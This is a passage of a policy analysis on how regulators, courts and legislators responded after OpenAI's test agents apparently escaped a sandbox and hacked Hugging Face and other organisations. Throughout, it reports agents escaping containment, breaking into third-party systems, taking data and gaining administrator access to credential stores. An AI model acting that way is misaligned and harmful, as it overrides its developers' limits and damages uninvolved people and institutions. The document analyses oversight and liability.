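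Some engineers are working on the more basic problem of identifying whose agent is involved. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, describes the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on 10 November. It is meant to work roughly like the domain name system for websites, so that a victim can trace an AI agent to whoever launched it. This could help with agents that companies deploy on purpose, but it seems much less useful for an agent that has escaped from a test, since nobody would have registered it for use on the internet and it might be trying to hide.

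### Staff, money and expertise

Four bodies come up most often in discussions of who should watch frontier developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American networks. The FTC and the EU's AI Office enforce the law against companies. The figures in the table are approximate and date from 2024 and 2025, before the incidents.

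| Authority | Size | Powers over a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in the 2024 federal budget, for its predecessor | Tests models by voluntary agreement |
| CISA | 2,400 staff in late 2025, down from 3,300 that January; a budget of $3 billion | Mostly advice; it can give orders to federal agencies |
| FTC | 1,200 staff; $426 million | Can demand documents and testimony, and sue |
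| EU AI Office | 125 staff | Can demand information and evaluate models, and since August 2026 can seek fines |

The largest AI companies are much richer than the FTC. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. At that rate, the company takes in as much as the FTC's yearly budget in about eight days. The FTC also has to review mergers, pursue telephone scams and make sure funeral homes disclose their prices. One big case can occupy its lawyers for years. In December 2020, it sued Meta over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and it lost in November 2025.

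An authority can start a case with a small team, even against a richer company. The front page of California's complaint names eight lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta, and Alabama's subpoena contains sixteen requests. Resources matter more later, when the company's lawyers contest every request and each side hires expert witnesses.

Enforcers may find technical experts harder to hire than lawyers. Federal salary scales capped pay at $195,200 for most civil servants in 2025, while AI developers were paying their best-known researchers millions. The federal government has excellent hackers at the National Security Agency and the FBI, so it should have no trouble working out how someone got into a server. It has far fewer people who could judge whether a sandbox was secure enough to contain a particular model, which a case about careless testing would depend on.

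The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* contains the kind of mistake that expertise prevents. It describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI had not released the model, a research prototype that escaped from an internal test. A press officer may just have chosen the word loosely. But several AI laws treat released and unreleased models differently, and a lawyer who made the same mistake in a court filing would give OpenAI an easy objection.

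California has tried to deal with this. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* quotes Bonta as saying that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation. The office had also helped oversee OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 and told the company that it had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products. Bonta's staff therefore already knew the company well when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which may be part of why California was the first state to sue over the intrusion.

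### What a subpoena can get

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, but the recipient can delay it in many ways. A company can object that a request is too broad, withhold its lawyers' advice, black out passages and negotiate over the rest. If it still refuses, the authority generally has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. The FTC's civil investigative demands work similarly.

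Bonta served California's subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had by then produced only publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the state's account is accurate, the company withheld most of what a regulator would need, and a court fight over the subpoena alone could have taken months.

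Suing may have been partly a way to get around this. Once a civil case begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. A lack of information can therefore lead an authority to sue earlier than it otherwise would. It then has to write its complaint before seeing the evidence, and California makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that a plaintiff does not yet know first-hand.

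Congress also has the power to compel witnesses. Altman turned down an invitation to the Senate hearing, but a subpoena would have been mandatory. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice brief published the day before the hearing, argues that the government must evaluate systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. Unlike a prosecutor, a congressional inquiry does not need a suspect or a plausible charge to do this, and it could look at all the developers together, along with contractors such as Irregular. It is therefore better suited than a lawsuit against one company to questions such as why several companies relied on the same faulty test environment.

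### Unfair and deceptive practices

Most of the official demands rest on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the states have similar statutes. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

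The unfairness standard is hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. Neither Hugging Face nor its users could have done much to avoid it, but the known injury was modest and fell mainly on a company, not on consumers. The FTC would probably have to rely on the words "likely to cause" and argue that the next escape could be worse. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to treat a hotel chain's poor cybersecurity as an unfair practice. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to make its data security "reasonable", because the order was too vague to enforce.

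A deception claim is easier to fit to the facts. If a company falsely tells the public that it tests dangerous models under strict control, an authority can sue over the statement without proving what anyone intended the agents to do. States were already using this approach against OpenAI before the intrusion. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from June, accuses the company and Altman personally of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT.

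The FTC has weaker penalty powers than some states. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice until the company breaks an FTC order or a specific rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's main method of recovering money for consumers. So even if the FTC wins, the first result is likely to be an order about future conduct.

### California's lawsuit

California's complaint of 16 November is the fullest official account of what OpenAI may have done wrong, so it is the best evidence of what an authority can do with existing law. It is 31 pages long, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. Unlike Florida, California did not name Altman.

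The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, and that in the weeks before the intrusion the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Lopez's description of the test supports the state's argument, because the benchmark often set impossible tasks and a persistent agent might well look for a way round them.

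According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the complaint also lists incidents at RubyGems, the German wiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, and alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents got into their systems, and some of those agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

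Some allegations look weaker than others. The state refers to attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If it means the Medicare portal, the Australian government describes a much milder incident, involving aggregate statistics and no access to anyone's personal data.

California relies on two statutes. The first, its Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200 onward), forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI broke it by having deficient safety procedures, knowingly testing a dangerous product without oversight, and misleading the public about its safeguards. Under this law, a practice is "fraudulent" if the public was likely to be deceived, so the state need not prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

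The second statute is section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a polluting factory or a blocked river. Boone reports that Bonta considers OpenAI's conduct a nuisance because it puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint mentions power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. No agent is known to have damaged any of these, so the state must persuade the court that a risk of harm counts as a nuisance.

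Courts have disagreed about extending nuisance law to modern products. California counties and cities won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, but the case lasted from 2000 to 2019 and ended in a $305 million settlement. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a company that sold opioids. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law is probably safer than a nuisance claim.

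The state wants:

- an injunction, which is a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models;
- abatement, meaning an order to remove the nuisance;
- disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices;
- civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

Barmann also lists monetary damages, but the complaint's title includes only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, and damages are not an equitable remedy.

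The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is $200,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its late-2025 rate. If each of the 700 agents counts separately, the maximum is $1.75 million. Penalties for misleading statements can be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of misleading brochures and other messages about its pelvic mesh implants. The deception claim may therefore cost OpenAI more than the hacking. Profits are harder to estimate, because a test that goes wrong does not earn anything directly.

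An injunction would probably matter more than the money. To write one, the judge would have to define a safe test, and a vague order could be thrown out, as the FTC's order against the medical laboratory was. A shortage of technical expertise could therefore hamper the court as well as the plaintiffs.

OpenAI objected that California had singled it out. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. In an earlier statement, OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and much more computing power for monitoring what its models write as they reason (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

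The objection has some force, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had break-ins too. But OpenAI's agents did more, with more than 80 losses of control by the company's own count, and an office with the resources for only one difficult case will naturally pick the defendant with the worst record. The promised safeguards could help OpenAI by making an injunction look less necessary, but they could also hurt it by suggesting that better precautions were available before July. Barmann quotes Bonta's own version of the case, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", which needs no new law for AI.

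### Did the authorities with the most means act first?

The best-equipped authorities were not the first to act, which suggests that a lack of means does not explain the slow response. Alabama, a state of about five million people, issued the first subpoena. A public-interest nonprofit filed the first lawsuit over the intrusion, arguing that OpenAI had "straightforwardly violated California law", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The Justice Department has more staff and stronger powers than either, but it has brought no public case.

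The usual reply is that some of these authorities had a harder job than others. A state that sues under consumer protection law does not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, as a federal prosecutor would, and it faces a lower standard of proof. This is a good reply for the Justice Department, but it implies that capacity was not the obstacle there, because prosecutors with twice the staff would still be unable to prove intent.

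The FTC is a fairer comparison because it enforces similar law to the states, under the same standard of proof. Capelouto and Gold wrote that the FTC had launched its investigation earlier in the year, but it did not send its formal demands until 14 October, eight weeks after Alabama's, and it had not sued by early December. The investigation's larger scope may explain some of the delay. Alabama asked one company about one intrusion and others like it, while the FTC is investigating several companies and covering marketing and privacy as well as security. The FTC also has less to gain from suing quickly because its power to fine is weak. Limited capacity therefore seems to explain part of its pace, though the weak power to fine may matter more than the shortage of staff.

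When California filed, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Boone. This could mean that states can afford to sue OpenAI when they want to. But those cases might also have left some states without consumer protection lawyers to spare for a second one, especially if no resident had obviously lost anything.

Lack of capacity best explains the delays when authorities had no information. No authority could act on Google's hacks for about four months, and Australia could not act on the Medicare breach for about three, because as far as anyone can tell nobody had told them. Lack of capacity is a much weaker explanation for the weeks after 21 July, when every government knew what had happened at Hugging Face and lacked only the details. Officials could demand those details, which took 30 days in Alabama.

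### Low capacity as a budget decision

Legislatures and agency heads created much of this shortage through their own decisions. In 1995 Congress gave up its own source of technical advice when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 permanent staff and cost some $22 million a year. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, midway through its inquiry into Chinese attacks on phone companies. The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources, but the board cost little and had recently published a severe report on Microsoft's security. Such a board would have been an obvious choice to investigate the break-ins of 2026.

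CISA lost about a quarter of its staff during 2025, and that year the White House proposed cutting its budget by nearly $500 million. Neither was related to AI agents, so they are poor evidence that anyone wanted to protect AI companies. But the staff losses left the agency with fewer people to help when security incidents involving AI agents occurred.

More money would not have solved every problem. An agency that received a large grant in August could not have hired and trained a team by October, and salary limits would have kept some experts away whatever its budget. More staff would not have revealed Google's hacks either, because there was no legal duty to report them, and California's SB 53 covered only much more serious incidents. A duty to report hacks like these would cost the government very little.

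A legislature could always have spent more, so a shortage alone doesn't show a lack of political will. A more informative test is whether an agency's leaders wanted more resources and failed to get them. Bonta was adding AI expertise before the intrusion. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, sought a smaller budget in 2025, asking Congress for about $384 million for the following year, a tenth less than the agency had, and planning to cut its staff to about 1,100. He could not have known what OpenAI's agents would do a year later. The FTC's 2028 budget request, due early in 2027, will be the first it has prepared since the break-ins became public.

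## Political will, and how to tell whether it is missing

Critics often blame the slow response on a lack of political will, which they usually infer from the inaction itself. If the only evidence that Congress lacked the will to pass a law is that it passed no law, the explanation is circular. Linn Hammergren, a scholar of legal reform, complained in 1998 that political will is "never defined except by its absence". The UK government's *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will*, a note for foreign aid workers, repeats her complaint and quotes the researcher Heather Marquette, who compares the phrase to "a resigned shrug to end a difficult conversation".

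A useful test needs evidence of will that does not depend on the outcome. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, offer a definition that makes this possible. In their view, political will exists when a group of decision-makers:

- is large and powerful enough to get a policy adopted and carried out;
- sees a particular problem in the same way and agrees that the government must deal with it;
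- is committed to supporting a remedy;
- agrees on the general kind of remedy, which must have some chance of working.

An observer can check for signs of political will before the outcome is known. Voting rules determine who can block a policy, and politicians' speeches show whether they are worried about the same thing. Assigning money or staff to a problem is a sign of commitment, and so is making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. A remedy with no funding or penalties suggests that its supporters don't expect it to work.

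On this definition, political will is always the will to do a specific thing, so a government can be determined to build data centres but have no will to punish a careless test. Will is also an intention, so a government can have it and still fail. Post and colleagues count capacity as part of will because leaders who create a programme and then underfund it probably never meant it to succeed, but a shortage that nobody chose is not evidence of unwillingness.

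### Federal AI policy since January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Biden's order had told developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, including tests of how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of this kind. The order would have kept the department informed about such testing, though it might not have helped much, because it covered test results, not accidents, and Biden's officials never finished the rule that would have made the reports regular.

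The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations were about building and selling AI faster, and one called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, in case they unduly burdened AI innovation. The plan also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats and recommended that CISA update its incident response guidance to account for AI, so the administration was thinking about AI security incidents a year before the one at Hugging Face.

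Much of the federal debate has been about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump then turned to an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones. A president can't override a state statute by executive order, as Representative Ted Lieu's office pointed out the next day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

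In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get access to it. The White House debate then shifted towards the security risks of the most capable models, and in June Trump signed the order telling prosecutors to prioritise AI-enabled hacking. Senator Josh Hawley said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that by September officials were informally testing some advanced AI. A White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes Trump's orders as running from "clearing barriers in January 2025 to frontier security in 2026".

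But the administration still did not want to regulate. On 29 September Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The commitment is voluntary, though Trump described it as "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

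A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). Within about a week, however, the task force had ordered companies to report incidents immediately, a tougher demand than anything Congress had imposed.

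### Who had to agree

A new federal law needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 of the 100 senators, and either the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers. The leaders of each chamber also control what comes to a vote. Republicans held the House, the Senate and the White House throughout 2026, so the people whose support a bill needed are easy to list.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 15 September that AI companies "can self-police". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that he had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but publicly questioned whether it would gain support. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any proposal to reach a vote.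 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board to set enforceable standards, given the board access to new models 45 days before release, and required developers to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the request. His objection is weaker evidence of missing political will than a lost vote would have been, because any senator can block such a request and the bill was so new that it did not yet have a number. But a bill like this would normally go through his committee.

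So too few decision-makers were willing to support a new statute. Enforcing existing law requires far fewer people and does not involve Congress. Trump wrote in September, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He was probably wrong about criminal law, because intent is hard to prove. But a president who believes this has no reason to wait for Congress. By early December, his administration had demanded documents and testimony but had not brought a case.

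### Whether they saw the same problem

In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Politicians were soon arguing about extinction and hacking at the same time. Johnson said the fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and what Trump called a "hoax" was the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity. Neither man was denying that agents had broken into Hugging Face.

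Post and colleagues explain that people who intend to solve different problems do not share a single political will. Hawley described AI agents as products that a company might make recklessly, giving the examples of a crashed emergency room and a bank that could not pay out its customers' money. Cruz spoke of a race with China and a patchwork of state laws. Democrats mostly wanted safety standards. Someone who fears extinction has reason to want limits on development, while someone who sees a defective product wants the victims to be able to sue.

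Nearly everyone could have accepted that the break-ins were a problem, but the argument about extinction may have drawn attention away from them. Solender found, however, that the warnings had also revived older bipartisan proposals. Still, AI did not become a high priority for Republicans. Several senators said there was no in-depth discussion of AI regulation at their party's policy lunch on 15 September.

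### How committed they were

Warner told the Senate that every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to move. Politicians risk little by making such statements. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that a group of House Democrats demanded that Johnson delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. They also risked little, because they made the demand seven weeks before an election and, as the minority, could not change the schedule.

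Hawley's commitment is more believable because it put him at odds with his president and most of his party. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, was prepared to wait even though he co-sponsored Warner's bill. He told reporters that senators should return to Washington before the election only if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and that otherwise they should deal with it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

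The Joint Commitment does badly on this test. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as inviting companies to press ahead and police themselves. It calls for layers of controls and audits, but it is only "morally binding", so nobody can sue or fine a company for ignoring them. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence of commitment because agency staff have to read the answers.

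### The bills and what they would do

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The best-known response to the hacking is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system offered to others is covered only if it also earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

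Rozen (2026) explained in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill targets a "loss-of-control scenario", its term for a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. But an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a system that the company offers to third parties. As introduced, the bill would therefore probably not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 6 August Lieu said that the continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year, and in November he still hoped it would pass in the lame-duck session.

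The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, deals more directly with the gap in hacking law. According to the most detailed public account, a Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the CFAA so that developers could face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. State attorneys general could also bring cases.

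"Should have known" is much easier to prove than intentional access. A company running a hacking test could hardly deny knowing that its models might hack, so a trial would be about whether its sandbox was a reasonable precaution. The bill could not be used to punish anyone for what happened in July, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

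| Proposal | Main remedy | Latest public step by early December | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders from Homeland Security | In a House committee since July | Broadband Breakfast |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Introduced around 1 October | 葉 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Public safety frameworks, with limits on state laws | Summary of a revised version on 19 November | Broadband Breakfast |
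| AI Safety Board bill (Warner and Schatz) | Enforceable technical standards | Blocked on 29 September | Roll Call |
| Testing bill (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Federal programme to assess advanced AI | Sponsors asked for a vote in September | Solender |
| Anthropic's draft | Court orders against imminently catastrophic models | Leaked on 16 October | The Next Web |

Two House members have also proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Some of these ideas are compatible, and Congress could pass several of them together. But between them, the sponsors have so far proposed putting the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the courts in charge.

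### Preemption as the price of a law

Disagreement over whether federal law should override state AI laws has done the most to hold up legislation. Cruz said that federal standards for advanced AI "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Lieu would accept federal rules that set a minimum but not rules that stop states from going further.

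The FRONTIER Act ran into this problem. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. In November Trahan published a summary of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but no bill text followed. Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said he was frustrated.

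He may well have been sincere, since inaction like this does not require anyone to be insincere. The UK government note recommends treating such failures as collective action problems, in which people who would all gain from acting together can't agree on how to do it. Most senators might prefer some AI law to none and still hold out for their own version. Cruz had wanted preemption before the hacking started, so he could gain little by passing a safety law without it. Democrats could lose California's and New York's laws if they agreed to preemption.

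This is the best-supported cause of weak will, because the negotiators described the dispute on the record and their account fits how the bills stalled. But it explains only why Congress failed to legislate, not why a federal agency that already had a usable law did not go to court.

### China and the economy

Republican leaders gave competition with China as their main reason for restraint. Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said she did not want to fall behind, and Senator Rick Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, according to Roll Call. They had said such things for years, so there is no reason to think they invented the argument to excuse inaction over Hugging Face.

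This argument is fair against a moratorium but weak against most of the bills, because having to report a break-in within 15 days does not slow a company's training of its next model. Since November 2025, China has itself required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The administration was also willing to restrict the industry when it saw a national security reason, as with the export controls of June 2026.

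Economic dependence on AI may matter more than politicians admit. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although he warned that some other growth would have taken its place. Trump wrote in September that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that investors sold off $2.5 trillion of technology shares in the days after the midterm elections, which Smith thinks was partly a reaction to the coming change of power in Congress.

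A politician who watched that happen would hesitate to back anything that investors might dislike. But a rule about sandboxes threatens the boom far less than limits on data centres do, so leaders could have acted on hacking without endangering the economy. Their caution looks more like a general reluctance to be seen regulating AI than a judgement about any particular rule.

### Lobbying and campaign money

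Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on AI and many other subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Campaign money is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set aside $65 million for its own groups, mainly for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports regulation. The campaign figures come from early in the election cycle, so the final totals must be higher.

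Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Other legislators would have noticed, whatever happened to Bores, and money can deter them without changing any votes. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. No public evidence connects that gift to any decision about OpenAI, and the FTC is investigating the company.

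The timing is evidence against money as the main cause. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the House voted to suspend state AI laws that May, but Leading the Future didn't start until August. Donors also often give to politicians who already agree with them. The industry is divided too, since OpenAI says it wants federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". The effect of lobbying is clearer in the details of laws, such as the cuts to California's SB 53, than in whether Congress acts at all.

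### Opinion polls and the midterm elections

Most Americans wanted more regulation well before the incidents. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far.

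A majority in a poll puts little pressure on politicians if voters care more about other things. Raile, Raile and colleagues argue in *Defining Public Will* (2014) that public will takes more than majority opinion, because people also need the resolve to keep pressing for a remedy together. Their case study is gun control, where large majorities have supported background checks for years but Congress has not passed them. Smith notes that AI was rarely a headline issue in the 2026 campaign. Members of Congress who did nothing about rogue agents therefore ran little risk of losing their seats over it.

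Voters nevertheless gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and House Democrats have elected Lieu as their caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in the party's House leadership. Industry leaders were bracing for this change before the vote, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can still veto bills.

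### Restraint as a policy, and blocked majorities

Not legislating can be a considered choice. Cruz told the Senate that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", and Dickinson's argument that legal change should be rare and modest would support him. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. If that is the policy, critics who say political will is missing are objecting to what the government wants.

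One way to tell considered restraint from indifference is to look at what else a government does. If it thinks existing law is enough, it should use that law. The FTC's investigation is some evidence of considered restraint, as is the Joint Commitment's statement that it may make sense over time to turn the companies' promises into law. The campaign against state laws is harder to reconcile with restraint, because a government that doesn't yet know which rules will work should want some states to try them. Supporters of preemption reply that 50 sets of rules would be a heavy burden, especially on small companies, but most laws for frontier developers don't apply to small companies.

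A majority may also have wanted to act but been unable to. Post and colleagues mention divided government, in which different parties hold Congress and the presidency, as one way this happens. That does not explain 2026, when one party held both. The Speaker's control of the schedule and the Senate's 60-vote rule could still have blocked a majority, but none of the main bills reached a full vote, so nobody knows whether a majority existed. If the new House passes one of these bills in 2027 and the Senate minority or the president stops it, it will be unfair to say that Congress as a whole lacked the will.

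### Britain and Australia

British governments face far fewer obstacles of this kind. A prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a bill promised in the party's manifesto. In 2024 Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and it won a large majority. It had not introduced such a bill by early December 2026.

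On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. One good reason for this order is that most frontier developers are American, and a British law would have limited power over tests they run in the United States. A less flattering reason is that American technology companies promised £31 billion of investment in Britain in September 2025, and a government that wants the money will hesitate to be the first to regulate them. Whichever reason matters more, a blocked majority can't explain the delay in Britain.

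Before the Medicare breach, Australia had chosen to rely mostly on existing law to govern AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails the government had proposed the year before. After the breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November Information Age was reporting plans for a crackdown on AI. Such minor effects are unlikely to have changed the government's mind. It probably mattered more that the government was the victim this time, and that OpenAI had taken three months to tell it.

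## AI exceptionalism: special rules or special leniency

Politicians who want an AI bill and those who trust AI companies to police themselves both treat AI as a special case. This view, called AI exceptionalism, holds that AI differs enough from other technology to need its own legal treatment. People use the term for two separate claims. One is that AI needs its own rules because general law deals badly with what it does. The other is that AI companies should be exempt from some rules that other companies must obey, because the technology is too unpredictable or too valuable.

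A person can believe either claim without the other. Someone who wants inspectors inside every frontier developer, and full liability for any damage, believes only that AI needs its own rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill from September 2025, comes close to leniency alone. It would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations that held them back, renewable for up to ten years in total. (The name refers to a regulatory trial, not to the kind of sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped from.)

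Congress has given another industry, nuclear power, both special rules and special leniency. Nuclear plants need a federal licence and must follow rules that don't apply to coal plants, but the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay after an accident.

A third view rejects both claims and treats an AI company like any other company. Ben Rossen, an OpenAI lawyer, sounded close to this view in 2025. According to IAPP's *Navigate 2025*, he told a meeting of privacy professionals that consumer protection, tort and product liability law "already exist to regulate AI", though people commonly think AI is largely unregulated. OpenAI would now struggle to argue that no law covers a careless test, but it can still argue that its test was not careless.

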